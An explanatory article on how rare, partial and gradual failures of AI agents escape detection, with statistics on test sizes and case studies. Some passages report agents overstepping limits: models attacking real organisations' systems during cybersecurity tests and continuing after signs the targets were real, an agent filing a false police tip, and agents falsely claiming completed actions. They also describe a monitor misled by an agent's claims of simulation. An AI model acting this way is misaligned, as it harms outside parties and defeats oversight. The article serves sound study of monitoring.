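# Gradual, partial and edge-case failures of AI agents, and how to detect them

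## What gradual, partial and edge-case failures are

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Developers now use agents for work with real consequences, including changing code, managing databases and serving customers. An agent that does this work correctly almost every time can still fail on unusual requests (an edge-case failure), for one group of customers (a partial failure), or slightly more often each week (a gradual failure). These failures barely change the agent's average success rate, and many raise no error, so they can continue for weeks before anyone notices. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from reliability engineering, which dealt with similar problems in machines and computer systems long before AI agents existed.

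### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived damaged. The agent looks up the order in the shop's database, reads the refund policy, instructs the payment service to return $60 to the customer's card, and writes, "I have processed your refund." Each request the agent sends to outside software is a *tool call*, and the reply is a *tool result*. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes the tool calls to the database and the payment service and returns the results to the model.

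A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, here from the customer's message to the agent's last reply. The *trajectory*, also called a transcript or trace, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in that run. Trajectories can be very long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers almost 6,400 of them from cybersecurity tests, many as long as a novel.

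An agent's final message may not match what happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether $60 went back to the right card.

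*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. It judges correctness by what the system is for, since the written specification can itself be wrong. If the shop's policy text omits the rule against refunding gift cards in cash, and the agent refunds one in cash, the service has failed even though the agent followed the text.

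### Four patterns of failure

An *edge-case failure* occurs only under an unusual input or combination of conditions. For example, a customer pays for two items partly with a gift card and partly with a credit card, then returns one item, and the agent refunds its full price to the credit card. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same pattern in ordinary software, where a fault lies dormant until a particular input activates it. The refund agent might handle ten thousand simple orders without any sign of the problem before one like this arrives.

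An *intermittent failure* appears in some runs of the same task and not in others. Given the same message about the same order, the refund agent checks in one run whether the shop has already paid the customer back, but skips the check in another and pays twice. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, ten attempts at each task in OSWorld, a collection of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so it failed intermittently on roughly four tasks in ten.

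The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *partial failure* (2015) entry, defines a partial failure as the loss of some, but not all, required functions. An agent that serves many people can also fail for only some of them, so a *partial failure* here means one that affects part of the traffic or part of the task while the rest works. For example, refunds to customers of one bank might never arrive, or the agent might pay every customer correctly but never record the returned shoes in the stock list.

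A *gradual failure* is a decline in small steps. It can happen within one long run, as when a customer returns twelve items in a single conversation and the agent begins to confuse them near the end. It can also happen over weeks, as when the shop keeps adding products and changing its rules, nobody updates the agent's instructions, and the share of wrong refunds rises from 1% to 3%. *Z94.16*, IISE's industrial engineering glossary, adds that people can anticipate a gradual failure through examination or monitoring, but not a sudden one.

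One defect can fit several of these descriptions. The same glossary uses "degradation failure" for a failure that is both gradual and partial. If the refund agent relies on an exchange-rate table that nobody updates, only foreign customers receive wrong amounts, and the amounts get worse as the rates move. Failures can also change character over time. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical course for incidents in Microsoft's cloud service. Minor faults build up while the system compensates for them, then users begin to have problems while the system's own health checks still detect none, and finally the whole system may go down. A program that slowly uses up a computer's memory follows this course.

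Any of these failures can be loud or silent. A failure is loud when, for example, the payment service returns an error and the refund agent passes the customer to a human colleague. A *silent failure* raises no error and leaves an output that looks normal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 trajectories from simulated customer service. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent said it had completed an action that had not taken place. The figure was only 3% for failed telecom runs, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently, although Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause. The percentages are approximate, because Advani classified the messages by matching phrases and left about a fifth of all failures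 as ambiguous. In older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

### How often, where and how bad

Teams usually sum up an agent in one number, the share of runs that succeed. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs. Its score of 98% combines three things that matter separately to the shop: how often the agent fails, where the failures occur, and how bad each one is.

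The *failure rate* is the share of runs that fail, under a stated definition of failure and a stated mix of tasks. Suppose one agent fails at random on one order in fifty, while another fails only on gift-card orders, which make up one order in fifty, and fails on all of them. Both succeed on 98% of orders. Trying again will usually work for a customer of the first agent, but never for a gift-card customer of the second. If the share of gift-card orders doubles in December, the second agent's success rate drops to 96%, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy scores in general for hiding such differences and proposes twelve separate reliability metrics as a remedy.

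To find out where failures occur, analysts divide runs into *slices*, which are subsets of runs that share a property, such as a server type, a customer or a kind of task. Suppose one of the shop's servers handles 10 of the 1,000 runs and half of those fail, while 15 runs fail everywhere else. A customer whose request reaches that server has a 50% chance of a wrong refund. Yet repairing the server would raise the overall score only from 98% to 98.5%, because an average gives every run equal weight and a small slice contains few runs. A score for a whole quarter has the same weakness, because it averages the good weeks at the start with the bad weeks at the end.

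A success score counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. A refund that arrives a day late lowers it as much as a refund of $6,000 instead of $60. Avižienis and colleagues grade severity by comparing the harm of a failure with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are similar in size, and in a catastrophic one the harm is orders of magnitude greater. For agents, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also considers whether the action is reversible, and lists financial transactions and deleted data as irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a high average.

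### Monitors

A busy shop cannot have people read every trajectory, so it needs a *monitor*, meaning any automatic check that reads them and flags suspected failures. A simple monitor for the refund agent would compare each message confirming a refund with the payment records, while a more elaborate one would have a second AI model read the whole trajectory. Some monitors work while the agent is still acting and can stop it or call in a person before the money is sent.

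A monitor can miss real failures or flag good runs. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really failed. If 20 refunds went wrong and the monitor flagged 50 runs, 15 of them real failures, its recall is 75% and its precision is 30%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good runs that the monitor flags. This rate is easy to confuse with precision, but a monitor with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because good runs far outnumber failed ones.

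The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of runs, between the start of a failure and its discovery. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded delays of 13 hours to 60 days in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates.

### Three sources of rare failure

Some rare failures come from the randomness in how a language model generates text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unlucky draw can put a wrong digit in the refund amount, even on an order that the refund agent nearly always handles well. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that one fixed input produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled once. To find these failures, a tester repeats the same task many times.

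Developers can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers from commercial model services still vary at this setting. The order of the arithmetic can depend on how busy the server is, and because computers round numbers as they calculate, a different order sometimes changes which token is picked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed this effect for three smaller models and still saw inconsistent results. One of the models, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29% of single runs but completed only 20.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. Small changes in the computer environment can also make runs differ.

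Unusual inputs also cause failures, which testers can expose only by varying the request, not by repeating a standard one. Even a slight change in wording can matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", and they found that many models remained sensitive to such rewording. Inputs and chance also interact, because an agent may interpret the same vague request differently from run to run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to make the success criteria explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

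The software and servers around the model can fail while the model works as usual. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and error responses, and most models coped well, but an agent can see that kind of fault. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven of the 15 answered at least one mistaken request as if nothing were wrong, for example by ignoring a filter with a misspelled name. If the shop's database did the same, a request for one customer's orders could return everybody's, and the refund agent would see no error message. Computing resources can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench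 2.0, a coding benchmark, between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Finding faults in the surroundings means breaking tools on purpose and comparing results by server, software version and date, because even a thousand repetitions on one healthy test machine would miss them.

### Recognising a failure

All of these rates assume that failed runs can be told from good ones. This is fairly easy for refunds, because payment records settle most cases. Research summaries have no such record, and two experts may disagree about the same summary. Avižienis and colleagues accepted that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Automatic tests do not remove this difficulty. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted the run as a failure, although the customer got a better result than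 the test's designers had planned for.

Tests can also pass faulty code. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents on security tasks, including security omissions in code that passed its tests. Huang and colleagues define gray failure as this kind of mismatch, in which at least one user observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy.

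Wu's record of the personal assistant shows how much detection can depend on a person reading the output. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 silent incidents. A person discovered about 70% of them this way, while more than 4,000 automatic tests mostly continued to pass. This is one system with one operator, so the percentage may not apply to others. The count also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Similarly, a shop that checked only its refund agent's closing messages would record very few failed refunds, even if many customers were still waiting for their money.

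## How such failures escaped notice in real systems

Four of the five cases below come from detailed accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published about failures its own checks missed. The fifth concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Two of the five are declines in quality that affected only some users. The other three are rare actions by agents on computer systems that belonged to outsiders.

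### Three server faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The earliest fault, a routing error, began on August 5. Anthropic had configured some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once, and some ordinary, shorter requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

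These percentages understate how many people the fault reached, because each person sends many messages. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The harm was also uneven because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-up messages too. One user could therefore get a long series of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

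The next fault produced errors that anyone could recognise. On August 25 Anthropic deployed an incorrect setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

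The remaining fault was a bug in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. It affected how the software picks the next token. A large model is spread over many chips, so the software has to collect and sort the probabilities from all of them. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only about the least probable candidates. Because of the bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

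An earlier workaround had hidden this compiler bug for months. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared when the temperature was zero, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that corrected the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed, but this exposed the compiler bug.

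The compiler bug was also very hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user complaints consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

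Anthropic started investigating in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began, and deployed a routing fix on September 4, the thirtieth day. During those weeks, its engineers carried out their normal checks by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, trying the models by hand, and releasing changes to small groups of users first.

Anthropic says these checks failed in part because the evaluations were noisy. They also did not capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that makes a syntax error, for example, can read the error message and correct it, so the final test passes even though the work took longer. Anthropic also did not run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It now plans to do so to catch faults such as the misrouting of some customers' requests, which an evaluation on a correctly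 configured server cannot detect.

User reports were a better signal, but a confusing one. From August 26 to September 2, all three faults were active and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to reflect a random decline with no single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which looked routine. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty answers.

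### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API, so testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

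On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that governs how long the model works through a problem before it answers. At the old setting the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at the new setting but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed its decision. It had underestimated how much the small loss measured in its tests before release would matter to users.

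The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made its previous edits and tool calls. Anthropic intended the change to delete older reasoning once, when a session resumed after more than an hour idle, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session.

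Suppose a programmer asks the agent to reorganise a large program, goes to lunch, and returns 70 minutes later. From then on, each new request keeps only the latest block of reasoning. If the programmer sends a message while the agent is using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappears. The agent keeps working and reports no error, but it repeats itself, forgets decisions and chooses odd tools. This was an edge-case failure because it required an idle hour, but it could also become gradual within a single run.

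The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual components and of the whole program, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says the bug was missed partly because of the unusual condition and partly because of two unrelated experiments. One experiment ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed the problem even when they tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on April 10, which was 15 days after the bug first reached users.

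Some users also reported reaching their usage limits unusually quickly, a symptom few people would connect to a reasoning fault. Claude Code saves money by storing the processed text of a conversation and reusing it for the next request, but the deleted reasoning made the stored copy useless. Anthropic believes this explains those reports. During the investigation, the company also had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

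On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to make the agent less wordy, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the agent's standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The company was already looking for a fault by then, which probably helps explain why this failure lasted only four days.

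These dates made the decline hard for users to interpret. A user might have noticed worse answers in March, an improvement after April 10, and another decline a week later. Anthropic says that because each change affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company does not say what share of sessions the idle-session bug affected. It credits users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

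### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Thousands of people could notice that something was wrong in both of those episodes, but nobody was in a position to do so when Claude models entered real computer systems during tests in the first half of 2026.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one common test, capture the flag, the agent must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. The models run without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public products because the tests are meant to measure what they can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of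 a misunderstanding between the two companies.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 23 Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts and stopped its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had found three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious, the agent reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, the agent published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

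The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents, and four of those six were attempts at the same test that affected the same organisation. The earliest was in April, so it went undetected for roughly three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own records all along, and a search found it in two days once there was a reason to look.

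Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment to contain the agents. It had built up monitoring for its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss failures this rare, since a random 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of containing any of the six failures. The runs also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor could have had hours to intervene. Anthropic has since added a classifier that can block such actions in real time.

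The July review was incomplete. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose transcripts for the July review by searching for tests with possible internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs and the longest delay before discovery to about seven months. The seventh run was not among the 141,006 that Anthropic had counted, so the rate cannot be updated to seven in 141,006.

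Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July review, but it depends on the scan recognising signs of internet access and on Claude judging millions of transcripts correctly.

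Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the real systems were simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. Researchers had restarted the model Mythos 5 from points within its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

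The July report had also described it as somewhat encouraging that an internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real. When researchers restarted this model, it continued the attack in most attempts, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. A single run, whether it ends well or badly, gives very little information about how an agent will usually act.

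Some later experiments suggest that the failure was rare because the circumstances were rare. Anthropic built a simulated version of a cybersecurity test with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably exceed the rates in a fixed test, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, an agent that fails only a handful of times in 141,006 runs can fail most of the time in one unusual situation. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

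Anthropic also checked whether one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the original three incidents. It would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The agent had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor, and with those statements removed it flagged about 50%. The monitor did catch the incident with the research model, but only because the agent had written about the harm it was causing. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore make a monitor either less or more likely to catch a failure.

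### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's wider search had found no further incidents as severe as the four, but it had not ruled out milder ones. The company discovered one on September 28, 19 days after it published the September reassessment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted the Philadelphia police's tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website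 contained no description of a suspect.

The agent had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Like the refund agent's rules, which didn't cover gift cards, these instructions had a gap: they did not rule out sending forms. A monitor that only compared the agent's actions with this list might therefore have found nothing to flag. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

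The date of discovery, attributed to Anthropic, comes from a police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Based on that date, the failure took 72 days to detect. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while a note in Anthropic's own report gives October 8. Officers had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

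The spam filter was the only check that worked, and it probably prevented any harm to the murder investigation. But it did not alert Anthropic, the only party that could have recognised the tip as its agent's work. One more useless message has no obvious significance to a website that receives thousands. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which suggests that the earlier monitoring did not. It describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

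### OpenAI's search of its logs

OpenAI has been examining its own agents' activity since the Hugging Face break-in. One person briefed on the matter estimated that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour by mid-September, Reuters reported on September 25 (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). The number was still rising as staff read more logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. In several episodes the company had not noticed the agents' actions for months, and outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents.

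### What the cases have in common

The table lists the main failures. Where a company has not published when it discovered a failure, the delay shown ends on the date of the repair.

| Failure | Share or slice affected | Delay | What led to the discovery | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 30 days | User complaints | Noisy evaluations, not run continuously on the live service |
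| Compiler bug, 2025 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Investigation of user complaints | The bug came and went with batch size and other conditions |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | Sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | 15 days | User complaints | Unusual condition, hidden from staff by unrelated experiments |
| Three cybersecurity incidents, 2026 | 6 of 141,006 runs, all in one partner's tests | About 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Reliance on the test configuration and on samples of transcripts |
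| Fourth cybersecurity incident, 2026 | 1 run outside the 141,006 | About 7 months | Preparation of transcripts for METR | The July search missed a set of transcripts |
| False police tip, 2026 | 1 known run | 72 days | Anthropic found it; the company has named no trigger | Instructions did not forbid sending forms |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September | Months in several cases | Log searches and outside researchers | Volume of activity to review |

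The investigations into the quality declines and the cybersecurity incidents began with user complaints, a competitor's disclosure, or an independent organisation's request for records, rather than with the company's routine checks. Published incidents are a poor measure of how well routine checks work, because a failure caught before release rarely becomes one. Anthropic has published more detail than other companies, and these accounts are largely its own, so its prominence in the table doesn't show that its agents fail more often.

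The people affected reliably reported a failure only when they could see it. Programmers who use Claude Code all day can tell when it starts to forget things, and they know where to complain. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had not noticed, and the police had a false tip in their spam records for almost three months. Failures that harm people who don't use the product are therefore likely to be underreported.

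Published cases also over-represent failures that someone found, which distorts the delays in the table. A list compiled now can include a failure that began in the summer of 2026 and was discovered in two weeks, but not one that began then and will take a year to discover. The typical delay is therefore probably shorter among known cases than among all failures. Some failures are never found, for example because a company replaces the faulty software for an unrelated reason.

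## How many test runs are needed, and how to choose them

Anthropic's cybersecurity failures occurred in six of 141,006 stored runs, so a new test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed them. A tester can calculate in advance how many runs are needed to catch a failure of a given rarity, but the calculation relies on assumptions that often don't hold for agents. The choice of runs can also matter more than their number.

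### The chance of catching a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the refund agent paid a customer twice in 1 run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs would have only a 9.5% chance of including a double payment. Tests of 1,000 runs would include one on average, but some would include two or three and others none, so the chance of seeing at least one would be 63%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs. For a failure as rare as six in 141,006, a 95% chance would take about 70,400 runs.

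Both figures are close to 3 ÷ p. A 95% chance of detection requires (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, in natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The same relation gives the *rule of three*: if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 runs without a failure the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the agent's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

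Rabanser and colleagues suggest pass marks for agents such as success on at least 95% of runs, which takes 59 successes in a row to demonstrate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to a US standards agency by members of the same group, said that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and that no current agent came close. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000.

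If one run fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn against counting clean runs from before a repair to safety-critical software, because the repair can introduce a fault far worse than the old one. A new prompt or model version creates the same problem for an agent, so the cautious choice is to restart the count at zero.

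Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has been tested without a failure, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it a 50% chance of failing before it has run for that long again. If the refund agent passes 3,000 test runs and the shop handles 3,000 refunds a week, such an observer should put the chance of a failure in the first week at 50%.

### When failures cluster

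The figure of 70,400 runs assumes that failures are independent. Anthropic's six failures were not, because they came from only three fictional scenarios, and four came from the same one.

Suppose that the 141,006 runs had consisted of 1,000 scenarios with about 141 attempts each, and that only three of the scenarios could lead an agent to attack a real system. Two testers each do 70,400 new runs. The first picks a scenario at random for every run and has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The second picks 50 scenarios at random and runs each of them 1,408 times. The second tester can find a failure only if those 50 include at least one of the three dangerous scenarios, which has about a 14% chance of happening.

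Clustering weakens the rule of three in the same way. Suppose the refund agent passes 1,000 runs, ten on each of 100 orders. If an order either always fails or never does, nine of its ten runs add no information. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, rather than 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%.

Most agents fall between these extremes, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, called the design effect. If each task is run m times, n total runs give only as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. ρ is 0 if one result gives no clue to the other, and 1 if they always agree. At ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 refund runs give as much information as about 182 independent runs.

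The failure rate also becomes less certain. Six independent failures would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 13 for the long-run average number of failures per 141,006 runs. Three independent incidents would give an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 incidents, which is proportionally much wider.

Runs can also cluster by factors other than task. A thousand runs made overnight on one server share its software version and load, and a fault that appears only on busy afternoons might not occur in any of them. Spreading the runs over several days and machines takes little extra effort.

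Clustering helps a tester who knows where to look. In Anthropic's simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. At that rate, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing such an action at least once in two runs. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so an ordinary test would need more runs, but still far fewer than 70,400.

### What testing alone cannot establish

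Civil aviation requires critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this demanding target because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to such a standard. They started from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, with n as the number of inputs the software receives. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. That is over a million years for one copy of the software, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. A sound statistical estimate would take longer, because it requires more than one failure.

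The result assumes that testers examine only the software's inputs and outputs, and that the probability of failure per input stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changed, even more testing would be required. Littlewood and Strigini add that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, since a program's reliability in one environment does not carry over to another.

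Butler and Finelli identified one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets the flight standard, while software that receives one a month needs 16 days. They set this case aside because flight software receives inputs often, but many agents resemble the exception. A refund agent might handle one request a minute, and its developer can run thousands of simulated requests at once. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure, which is feasible but would cost $300,000 at ten cents a run.

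When test runs are easy to produce, the difficulty lies in checking the results. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. In a later retrospective article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, although others often credited them with one. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but that confidence then depended on whether the test software and the procedure for judging outputs were trustworthy.

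If the automatic check catches only half of the failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that a perfect check would support. If the check always misses one kind of failure, such as a refund the agent announces but never sends, more runs will not reveal it.

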